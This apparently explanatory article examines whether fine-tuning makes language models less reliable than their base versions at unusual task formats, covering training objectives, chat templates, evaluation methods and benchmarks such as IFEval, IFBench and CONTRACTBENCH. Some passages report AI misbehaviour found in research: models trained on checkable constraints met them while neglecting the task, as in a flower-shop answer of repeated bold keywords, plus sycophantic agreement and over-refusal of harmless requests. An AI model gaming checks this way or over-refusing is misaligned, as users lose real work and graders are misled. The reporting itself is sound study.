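# Does fine-tuning make language models less reliable than their base versions at unusual task formats?

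## What are base and fine-tuned models, and what makes a task format unusual?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant in two steps. They first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on example answers and rewards until it answers questions and carries out requests, which produces a fine-tuned model. Researchers call this extra training fine-tuning or post-training, and the names of fine-tuned models often include "instruct", "chat" or "it".

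Fine-tuning makes models far easier to use for everyday requests. Its effect is less obvious when a task has an unusual format and the model has to learn an unfamiliar convention from the prompt and follow it consistently. For example, a company might sort customer messages into two codes, K7 for delivery problems and Q2 for billing problems, that mean nothing outside the company. A model is shown four messages with their codes, then a fifth without one, and has to print only the missing code. Either the base model or the fine-tuned model could be more reliable at this.

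### From predicting text to answering requests

A base model is trained to maximize the probability it gives to the token that actually came next in the training text. Given the prompt "The capital of the United States is", an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, a base model adds tokens until it produces an end marker or runs out of room. It may answer a bare question, but it may also add five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. The paper described OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which set the pattern for later assistants.

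Their training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which maximizes the probability of a desired answer to each example prompt, token by token. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and contractors wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. It maximizes the score that a model of human preferences gives to the answers. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to score the preferred ones higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model so that its own answers scored well, while a penalty held it close to where it began. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, training looks for the model π that achieves

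maximum of E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In words, this is the expected reward minus the penalty weight β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Here x is a prompt, y an answer from the trained model π, r the reward model's score, and E the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when π and π₀ give every answer the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. The starting model is normally the SFT model, not the base model, so the penalty does not undo the changes SFT made.

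In the optimal solution, π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the trained model favors the higher-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. A slight preference among graders can thus become an answer that the model gives nearly every time, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) also point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (their β is the inverse of this one). Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty's purposes include preserving variety and keeping the model in the range where the reward model's scores are accurate.

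Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't require a separate reward model or sampling answers during training.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model to pass an automatic test as often as possible. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open assistants, introduced it as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective, but a checking program supplies the reward, which is ten points for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The tests covered mathematics and instructions with exact constraints, and the instructions made up half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts. Developers can therefore directly reward a model for keeping to a format.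 Recent recipes use several of these training stages in sequence. For example, in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### Examples in the prompt and chat templates

The sorting task relies on in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt contains several, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. They left open whether a model learns a new task from such examples or recognizes one from its training. In the sorting task, a model can recognize the difference between delivery and billing,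 which is common in web text, but only the prompt shows which of them goes with K7 and which with Q2.

For a base model, the task has to look like a document whose next piece is the answer:

```
Message: My parcel has not arrived.
Code: K7

Message: You charged me twice this month.
Code: Q2

Message: The courier left the box at the wrong house.
Code: K7

Message: My refund is smaller than the price I paid.
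Code: Q2

Message: The invoice shows the wrong amount.
Code:
```

The right continuation is Q2. A base model often keeps going and invents a sixth message, so the experimenter has to cut the output at the line break.

In the chat version, the same lines sit inside a chat template, the special markers that divide a prompt into user and assistant turns. The user's turn contains an instruction ("Sort the last message as in the examples. Print only the code."), the four examples and the new message, with a marker at each end. Another marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. The model is still continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that if the prompt lacks the marker for the assistant's turn, the model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it. Templates differ even between assistants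 that share a base model, and using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

The template also changes what a model writes. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, gave eight fine-tuned models prompts about themselves, with and without the template. With it, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". Without it, the same models produced disclaimers in 36% of answers, and their base versions in 12%. The template's markers may never have appeared in a base model's training data. In tests for *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base responded to chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. Some researchers therefore word the same task differently for each kind of model. In *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), fine-tuned models receive a request to describe something in a sentence, while base models receive an unfinished text that ends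 in "I would write the following:".

### What counts as unusual

A task format is unusual if it was rare among the prompts used for fine-tuning. Among the prompts for Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification. Most tasks were given as plain instructions, though some were given as few-shot examples or as the opening of a text to continue. Other developers use different mixes of prompts, so a format that is unusual for one model may be common for another. Four kinds of format are likely to be rare among ordinary requests.

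The clearest example of an unusual task format is one that requires the model to answer with an arbitrary code, such as K7 or Q2. These codes have no meaning of their own, and answering with only a code leaves out the courtesy and explanation that assistants learn to provide.

A rule or an example can also contradict usual practice. If the company filed delivery problems under "billing" and billing problems under "delivery", the four examples would convey the rule just as clearly, but a model would have to disregard the words' ordinary meanings to follow it.

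Another unusual format requires the model to continue a text as someone else. The company might drop the codes and ask for the next message an annoyed customer would send, including spelling mistakes. Base models are trained to continue texts by all sorts of writers, while fine-tuning concentrates on the voice of an assistant replying.

Finally, the prompt may be very long or densely packed. It might contain four thousand examples instead of four, or 200 unsorted messages for which the model has to return 200 codes in the right order. Each decision is as easy as before, but the model has many more chances to make a mistake.

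### Three ways to fail

Given the message about the invoice, a model might print "This looks like a billing issue, so the code is Q2." The judgment is right, but the form is invalid, and a program that expects two characters cannot use it. The model might instead print K7, which is valid in form but wrong. Or it might refuse, for instance by saying it can't handle customers' account details, which would be an over-refusal because the request is harmless.

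A single accuracy figure combines these failures. Suppose a fine-tuned model sorts 78 of 100 messages correctly and 22 wrongly, always in the right form, while its base version sorts 70 correctly, 15 wrongly, and gives 15 answers in an unusable form. The fine-tuned model scores higher on accuracy (78% to 70%) and on format validity, the share of answers in the requested form (100% to 85%). Among valid answers, however, the base model is right more often (82% to 78%). This last comparison may be misleading, because the messages on which the base model kept to the form may have been easier.

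Formatting alone can sharply lower a model's score. When Ettinger and colleagues added chat markers to the data for a late phase of base training, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout written in ordinary words, the model scored 46.02. The model had started including the markers in its answers, and most of the drop occurred because the scoring program could no longer extract the solutions.

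### Why open-weight families make the comparison possible

Researchers need both versions of the same model to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose complete weights and tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens) are available, with enough code to compute the full output probabilities for any input. A closed model takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Its users cannot remove the chat template or see how much less probable K7 was than Q2, and they rarely have access to the base version.

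Developers have published both base and fine-tuned versions of models in families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. The two versions share an architecture and a first round of training, so a difference between them on comparable prompts suggests an effect of later training. Some developers also release the weights after each training stage, as with Olmo 3 and *Apertus 1.5* (2026). *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 such checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base model, an SFT model and a model with further preference or reinforcement training. Newer families still include small base models, such as Qwen3.5-2B-Base and Gemma-4-E2B-Base, which *Puro-2B* (2026) uses for comparison. However, some models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no public base version.

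Fine-tuning is not always the only difference between the two models being compared. InternLM2 has two releases that could be taken for the base model, and the SFT version was trained from the one without additional pretraining. Base models can also be trained on assistant-style material. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, which in a trial run raised the average on their base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7. Comparing such a base model with its fine-tuned version may understate the effect of assistant training, because the base model has in effect already had some of it.

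### Two opposed expectations

There is good reason to expect fine-tuning to help, because the sorting task is essentially an instruction with a constraint on the output, and fine-tuning gives models a lot of practice with instructions. Graders preferred the answers of Ouyang and colleagues' largest fine-tuned model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. The fine-tuned models also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs. However, most of these requests were ordinary ones from customers, and the fine-tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax".

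The same training also gives reason to expect harm. SFT pushes probability toward one answer per prompt, and RLHF magnifies small differences in score, so both narrow what a model does by default. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. A narrow default is useful when the prompt leaves matters open, but it does harm when the model follows it even though the prompt asks for something else. In-context steerability, the ability to shift answers to fit a person or viewpoint that the prompt describes, depends on the model overriding its default. In the sorting task, the default might be a polite sentence where the company needs two characters.

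Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight base models with their fine-tuned versions and found effects in both directions. Fine-tuning made the models worse on average at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text, lowering d′ by 0.34 (d′ measures how well the answers separate the two classes, and zero is chance). But several base models were poor at judging whether negated statements were true, and fine-tuning corrected this. For both judgments, simple classifiers could recover the right answer from the models' internal states, so the errors arose mainly in how the models turned that information into answers. A small amount of data could determine whether fine-tuning helped or hurt. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments about news texts to the fine-tuning data, the models' answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages,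 but on chat messages the models tended to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human.

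## How can a base model be compared fairly with its fine-tuned version?

Giving both models an identical prompt can still favor one of them. Chat markers suit the fine-tuned model, which was trained on them, while an unfinished text suits the base model. Researchers also have to decide how many solved examples to show, whether to let the model write freely, how strictly to interpret its answer and how many attempts to allow. Each of these choices can widen, close or reverse the gap between the two models.

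### Chat markers, wording and examples

The chat template is the hardest difference to remove. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the base model produced gibberish in response to chat markers, so the researchers gave it plain text that began "Answer the following question", while the fine-tuned version kept its template. They asked both models open-ended questions, such as what fascinated them, and counted certain words. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. The researchers acknowledge that this gap mixes the effects of fine-tuning and the template. They suggest, but did not run, a cleaner test in which the base model's prompt would start with a few solved examples in a matching format.

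Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, got closer to a fair comparison by matching the wording. They studied why models abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. Their usual prompt had the user say "I believe the answer is (B)", but plain text has no turns to show who "I" is. They therefore gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B the sentence "The answer is (B)" and gave the fine-tuned version the same sentence inside its chat template.

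They then measured how much individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, contributed to the change in answer. The ten heads that carried the stated opinion most strongly in the fine-tuned model had less than half as much effect in the base model (0.051 against 0.116, where 1 means a head accounts for the whole change). The strongest heads for retrieving an answer had almost the same effect in both models. Wording cannot explain this pattern, but the template still could if it affected one group of heads and not the other.

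Fine-tuned models can usually read plain text, so a researcher can test them with and without the template. Maczan did this when counting "I'm just an AI" disclaimers. Without the template, fine-tuning raised the disclaimer rate by 24 percentage points, and the template added another 17. Some tests of retrieval from long prompts also remove the template. However, a fine-tuned model without its template is working in a format it rarely saw in training, so its result may understate how well it does in normal use.

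The number of solved examples matters for a similar reason. Without any, a base model may not continue the text with an answer, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could do the task. Several examples show it what to produce, but they also add formatting choices. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. It makes sense to test both models with no examples and with several, because testing without examples depends more on following instructions, while testing with several depends more on in-context learning.

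### Reading the answer

A researcher can let a model write its answer or compare the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of options. In the sorting task from the previous section, the second method compares the probabilities of K7 and Q2 and takes the more probable code as the answer. Suppose the right code is Q2, and a model gives a probability of 90% to "This" as its next word, 4% to Q2 and 1% to K7. The second method counts this as a correct answer, but the model would probably write "This looks like a billing issue". The method therefore hides format failures and refusals. It is still useful for testing whether a model can tell the two kinds of message apart.

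Whether models write their answers or have the answer options scored has a large effect on measured accuracy. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) ran eight small open-weight models on 52 tasks in several prompt formats. Accuracy always varied more between formats with written answers than with option scoring. With written answers, Gemma 2 9B's typical accuracy was 55%, and two standard deviations across formats came to 32 points. With option scoring, the figures were 66% and 3 points.

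Written answers need a parser, a small program that extracts the answer from the text. A strict parser accepts only "Q2". A lenient one also accepts "This looks like a billing issue, so the code is Q2", which helps assistants that add an explanation. The choice of parser also affects base models. If a base model prints Q2 and then invents a sixth message with the code K7, a parser marks the answer right if it takes the first code but wrong if it takes the last. The strict score is the relevant one if another program has to use the output, while the lenient score is a better measure of what the model can work out.

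The number of attempts can also change which model scores higher. If a model has probability p of solving an item, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a fine-tuned model solves 60 of 100 problems every time and never solves the others, while its base version has a 30% chance on every problem. With one attempt, the fine-tuned model scores 60% and the base model 30%. With ten attempts, the fine-tuned model still scores 60%, but the base model reaches 97%. Counting success in any attempt therefore favors models with more varied answers, and fine-tuning tends to make answers less varied. The measure is reasonable when something can pick out the right attempt, as a checking program can for some math problems. It is worthless for the sorting task, where flipping a coin ten times would produce the right code at least once 99.9% of the time.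 Averaging accuracy over the attempts avoids this problem.

### Separating format from judgment

When a model writes its answers, its success rate is the product of two numbers:

success = format validity × accuracy among valid answers

Suppose a base model gives 80% of its answers in the requested form and gets 75% of those right. Its success rate is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Its fine-tuned version gives 98% of its answers in the requested form but gets only 62% of those right, so its success rate is 0.98 × 0.62 ≈ 0.61. The success rates are nearly equal, but the base model breaks the form more often, while the fine-tuned model more often gives a wrong answer in the correct form. On 200 messages, the results might be as follows.

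| Result | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 120 | 122 |
| Valid but wrong | 40 | 74 |
| Invalid form | 40 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 |

A company using the base model would get 40 visibly unusable answers and could pass those messages to a person. The fine-tuned model would send 74 messages to the wrong department, with nothing in its answers to show the mistake.

Refusals lower format validity here, but they need to be counted separately because their cause and remedy differ from those of other format failures. A clearer example of the format might help a model that adds explanations, but it may do nothing for a model that treats the request as inappropriate.

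The company could also use software that blocks every output except K7 and Q2. The base model would then have to choose a code for the 40 messages on which it broke the form. Its success rate would be 60% if it got them all wrong, 70% if it guessed and 80% if it got them all right. The fine-tuned model's success rate would be between 61% and 63%. The two factors don't show where in its range the base model would land, because it may have broken the form on the hardest messages. A researcher would have to run the restricted version to find out.

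### How large a difference has to be

A one-point difference in success on 200 messages is well within sampling error. If each model sorts its own set of 200 messages, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.61 × 0.39/200), or 4.9 points, so the 95% margin is roughly ±10 points. The models differ much more clearly on the two factors than on overall success. The gap in validity is 18 points, with a margin of about ±6, and the gap in accuracy among valid answers is 13 points, with a margin of about ±10.

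Giving both models the same messages reduces the margin of error, because messages that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose only the fine-tuned model is right on 21 messages and only the base model is right on 19. The difference is still one point, but its margin is now 1.96 × √40/200, or about ±6 points. Without this pairing, each model would need almost 480 messages for the same precision. Pairing helps more when the models fail on the same messages, as two versions of one model are likely to do often. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 96 of the 200 messages, and pairing would not reduce the margin.

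### How much formatting alone changes a score

These margins cover only the choice of messages. The choice of prompt format can matter more, as Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules that change a prompt's separators, spacing, capital letters and option numbering without changing its meaning. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and kept the solved examples and their order fixed. They defined the spread as the highest accuracy across the formats minus the lowest. In one task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

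The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the base model LLaMA-2-13B. Ten formats can only give a lower bound on the spread, so the team also built FormatSpread, which searches a larger set by using most of its test items on formats that look especially good or bad. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Larger models, additional examples and instruction tuning did not remove the sensitivity to the prompt. The evidence on instruction tuning came from only one pair, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that instruction tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce this sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the fine-tuned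 Llama-2-70B-chat.

The two Falcon models also often differed in which formats worked well. When one format beat another with the base model, it did so with the fine-tuned model only 61% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Picking a format because it works well for one version may therefore put the other at a disadvantage. Testing more items would not correct this. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one led by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant in paired tests on 1,000 items.

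Much of the variation came from format validity, meaning whether an answer matched any of the allowed options. When models wrote out their answers, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For both Falcon models, accuracy correlated with the share of valid answers at 0.93 or higher, so when a format scored badly, the model had usually failed to give a valid answer. The correlation was weaker for the two smaller LLaMA-2 models (0.64 to 0.76), so for them the format had more effect on which option they chose.

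These figures describe models from 2023, and larger models have since become much steadier. On ten tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues measured average spreads of 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. The last two still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Most comparisons of base and fine-tuned versions use small open-weight models, for which the problem remains serious.

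Seleznyov and colleagues mainly set out to compare ways of reducing the spread. Further fine-tuning on prompts in varied formats raised accuracy considerably, but it reduced the spread significantly for only one of the eight models. Batch calibration, which takes less compute, worked better. It subtracts the average log-probability that a model gives each option across a batch of items, which corrects a general preference for, say, K7. This raised average accuracy for all eight models and reduced the spread for six. However, batch calibration relies on the answers being fairly evenly divided, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when 90% of the items had the same answer. Taking a majority vote over several formats cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3.

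The simplest safeguard is to run both versions in several formats and report the range, as Sclar and colleagues recommend. Another, used in the Spectrum Suite, a collection of steerability tests, is to give each model the best of several prompts. Choosing the prompt on items not used for scoring keeps a lucky result from inflating the score. Evaluators can also vary the type of question. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) presents the same question as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, so that a change in score reflects the format rather than the difficulty of the content.

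### The chess episode

A dispute about chess shows how easily people can mistake these choices for an effect of fine-tuning. Chess notation is well suited to continuation. Given "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", a model only has to write the next move. In a chat, the user instead describes the game and asks for a move.

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues text instead of chatting. According to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, when prompted correctly it consistently played legal moves at a rating of about 1800 to 2000, while ChatGPT played at around 1000. In November 2024 the blogger dynomight had a range of language models play the chess program Stockfish on an easy setting. *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a forum post about the test, describes a huge gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and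 the other 12 models.

One of dynomight's four proposed explanations was that sufficiently large base models can play chess but instruction tuning destroys the ability. The others were that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had seen more chess games, that model architectures differ in some relevant way, and that different types of training data compete with each other.

The comparison could not establish the first explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is not a base model. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes it as instruction-tuned. The comparison within OpenAI's models was therefore between two kinds of fine-tuned model, one for continuing text and one for chat. Dynomight could test both base and chat versions in other model families, and the gap between them was much smaller.

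Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model received the same query. A reader of the forum post objected that the query was worded as an instruction, which is not how researchers usually test base models. The base models might have played better if given only a game to continue, and the small gap in other families may be partly due to the query's wording.

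Illegal moves made the scores harder to interpret. The forum post cites tests by Adam Karvonen in which GPT-4 lost many games to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because it proposed illegal moves. An illegal move is similar to an answer in an invalid form, since the game cannot continue with it, however well the model has played. A win rate combines these failures with poor legal moves, just as a single accuracy figure in the sorting task combines invalid answers with incorrect ones.

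Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that dynomight later attributed most of the gap to the difference between continuing a text and answering in a chat. After extensive work on the prompts, dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play chess almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Fine-tuning had evidently not destroyed GPT-4o's ability to play, although the ordinary chat format had made it look that way.

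## When does fine-tuning make models better at keeping to a format?

Fine-tuning helps most clearly when the prompt tells the model what form the answer must take. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a chess position and two candidate moves and asked which move was better. Llama-3.1-8B was right 12.7% of the time and its fine-tuned version 52.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 42.7% and 52.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so weak chess alone cannot explain the base Llama model's score, and it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Hwang and colleagues credit the fine-tuned versions with better formatting and assume that both versions know equally little about chess. The fine-tuned models named one of the two moves far more reliably, but were barely better than guessing at picking the right one.

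### How much of the gain is just the form of the answer?

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, had already found this pattern in an older, smaller model. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others, each with a written definition and solved examples. Before fine-tuning, only 27% of T5's answers to classification tasks were among the allowed labels. Fine-tuning on a single instance of each training task raised this to 97% and increased the share of exactly correct answers from 12.78% to 43%.

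Among valid answers, accuracy was about 47% before fine-tuning and 44% afterwards, so the whole gain came from giving more valid answers. The slight drop may only mean that the valid answers T5 gave before fine-tuning were on easier items. A program that picked an allowed label at random scored 42.6%, almost the same as the fine-tuned model. With 200 instances per task, the model reached 52%, so additional training taught it more than the format.

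Kung and Peng also altered the instructions to see which parts mattered. In one experiment, they cut each definition down to its list of labels, or removed it altogether if the task called for free writing. In the sorting task, "Use K7 for delivery problems and Q2 for billing problems" would become "K7, Q2". Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models with full definitions. In another experiment, they trained models on examples whose answers had the right form but the wrong content. With up to 50 training instances per task, this made almost no difference either.

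They conclude that models may have learned superficial patterns, such as the output format, instead of learning to follow instructions. The results with altered instructions are weak evidence for this, because models with shortened definitions still had two correct examples in the prompt, and models with wrong examples still had a full definition. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower scores, so the fine-tuned models were using the examples' content. The comparison with random guessing is stronger evidence, but it applies only to training on very little data.

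Software that blocks invalid answers can provide some of the same benefit. T0, another fine-tuned model, gave an allowed label only 65% of the time and scored 34%, which is worse than guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed labels, it scored 51%, compared with 47% for their own fine-tuned T5 under the same restriction. None of their models had more than 7 billion parameters or had gone through RLHF, so these results mainly apply to early fine-tuning. Even among these models, Alpaca-7B, an assistant trained on a wide range of requests, depended more on what the definition said, and its score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 without the definition.

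### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test whose formats are much more varied than a list of labels. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request with one or more instructions that a short program can check, such as using no commas, writing an exact number of bullet points, putting the whole answer in JSON (a data format) or ending with a particular phrase. One of the 25 types of instruction, "Answer with one of the following options", is close to the sorting task.

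IFEval has a strict and a loose score. The strict score checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score checks the original answer and seven edited versions, and accepts the answer if any of them passes. The edited versions leave out the asterisks used for bold or italic text, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. Removing the first line keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from failing an otherwise correct answer. It can also pass an answer that should fail, for example by bringing an overlong text under its word limit, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement.

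In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, did so in 43.1% and 47.0%. The strict and loose scores are close, which suggests that extra opening and closing lines caused only a few of the failures.

The checks don't measure the quality of the answer, so a model can pass "mention the keyword at least three times" by writing nonsense around the keyword. IFEval also tests only formats that the prompt describes in words, so a high score does not show that a model can infer a format from examples.

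Wide coverage in the training data appears to matter for keeping to a format. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), fine-tuning on small, carefully selected sets of examples improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but fine-tuning on the full dataset gave better results on IFEval.

### Constraints that were not in the training data

A model may do well on IFEval because it was trained on the same 25 types of instruction. Many developers generate training prompts for this skill, and the developers of Nemotron-4 340B built theirs from IFEval's own list. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as writing every Nth word in French or including two statements for every question. At the time, some models with only 2 billion parameters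 scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

The team also compared successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table's last column gives results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
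| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Final release | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| DPO version with constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same with an added preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Between SFT and the final release, the model gained 9.6 points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, and 8.2 on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar ones. Further fine-tuning therefore helped about as much with both, although the IFBench scores stayed far lower. Novelty does not explain all of that gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench.

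They isolated the effect of novelty better by keeping the constraints the same and changing only the numbers in them. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

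Training models directly on constraints, using reinforcement learning on checkable answers, produced the largest gains. Pyatkin and colleagues used IFEval's constraints and 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench, and put several constraints in the same prompt. This raised the DPO version's IFBench score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12. Models trained this way sometimes satisfied the constraints but neglected the task. One prompt asked what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit and listed words to include. The answer consisted of those words in bold, repeated many times. Adding a reward for general answer quality restored most of the AlpacaEval 2 score but cut the IFBench gain to less than 5 points.

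Pyatkin and colleagues could not test base models before this training because those models have no chat template, but they did train both base and fine-tuned models on constraints and compare the results. In all three model families, starting from the fine-tuned model gave a higher IFEval score, while starting from the base model gave a higher IFBench score. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the base version reached 53.7% on IFBench and the fine-tuned version 45.9%. Earlier fine-tuning may have made it harder to learn rules that carry over to new constraints. But the base models also used a template that encouraged them to reason before answering, while the fine-tuned models kept their own templates, so the reasoning may explain the difference. The trained Qwen base model was also a poor assistant, scoring 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on GSM8K's school math problems.

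IFBench scores have since risen substantially. The highest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a collection of independent test results, is 83.3% for Grok 4.3, followed by 82.9% for Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. Fine-tuned models can evidently learn to follow these constraints. It is harder to tell how well they would handle new ones, because the IFBench constraints have been public since 2025 and developers may have trained on similar material.

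### Tool calls and exact copying

Some formats are strict because another computer system depends on them. A storage service might issue a download link that expires after ten seconds and stops working if a single character changes. An AI agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) has to pass on the link unchanged before it expires. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 33 tasks built around such requirements. In one, an agent receives three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds, so it has to start with the link that expires first. A simulated clock keeps the timing identical in every run, and a program checks whether the agent used each item unaltered and before it expired.

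The researchers ran 38 models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 77.8%. All ten models they list as base versions, including Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0%. They conclude that models acquire this ability during post-training.

The base models' 0% score partly reflects the interface. Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that base models lack a chat template and a format for calling tools, and every task requires tool calls. The base models wrote text that called no tool, and the checking program put every run in a catch-all category for failures. A base model that could copy a long link perfectly would have received the same score. The result matters to anyone who wants to build an agent from a base model without further preparation, but it doesn't show that base models are worse at copying or at meeting deadlines. To test that, researchers could put a few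 complete transcripts of successful tool calls in the base model's prompt, or ask it to continue a text by repeating a link.

Fine-tuning was not sufficient either. In four of the nine same-size pairs of base and fine-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned model also scored 0%. Qwen2.5 remained at 0% after fine-tuning at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and reached 23.2% only at 72 billion. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B produced valid tool calls but stopped after one or two failed attempts, whereas the 9-billion-parameter version tried other methods, waited when a service was down and succeeded in 56.6% of runs. Completing a task thus requires persistence and care as well as the tool-call format.

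Later fine-tuning can also undo some of the gain. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share one base model and differ only in post-training. Their success rates were 70.7%, 48.5% and 74.7%. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on 12 tasks and better on three. The drop was largest on tasks that require exact copying. GPT-5.1 never succeeded on the tasks with very long links and long access tokens, where GPT-5 succeeded every time.

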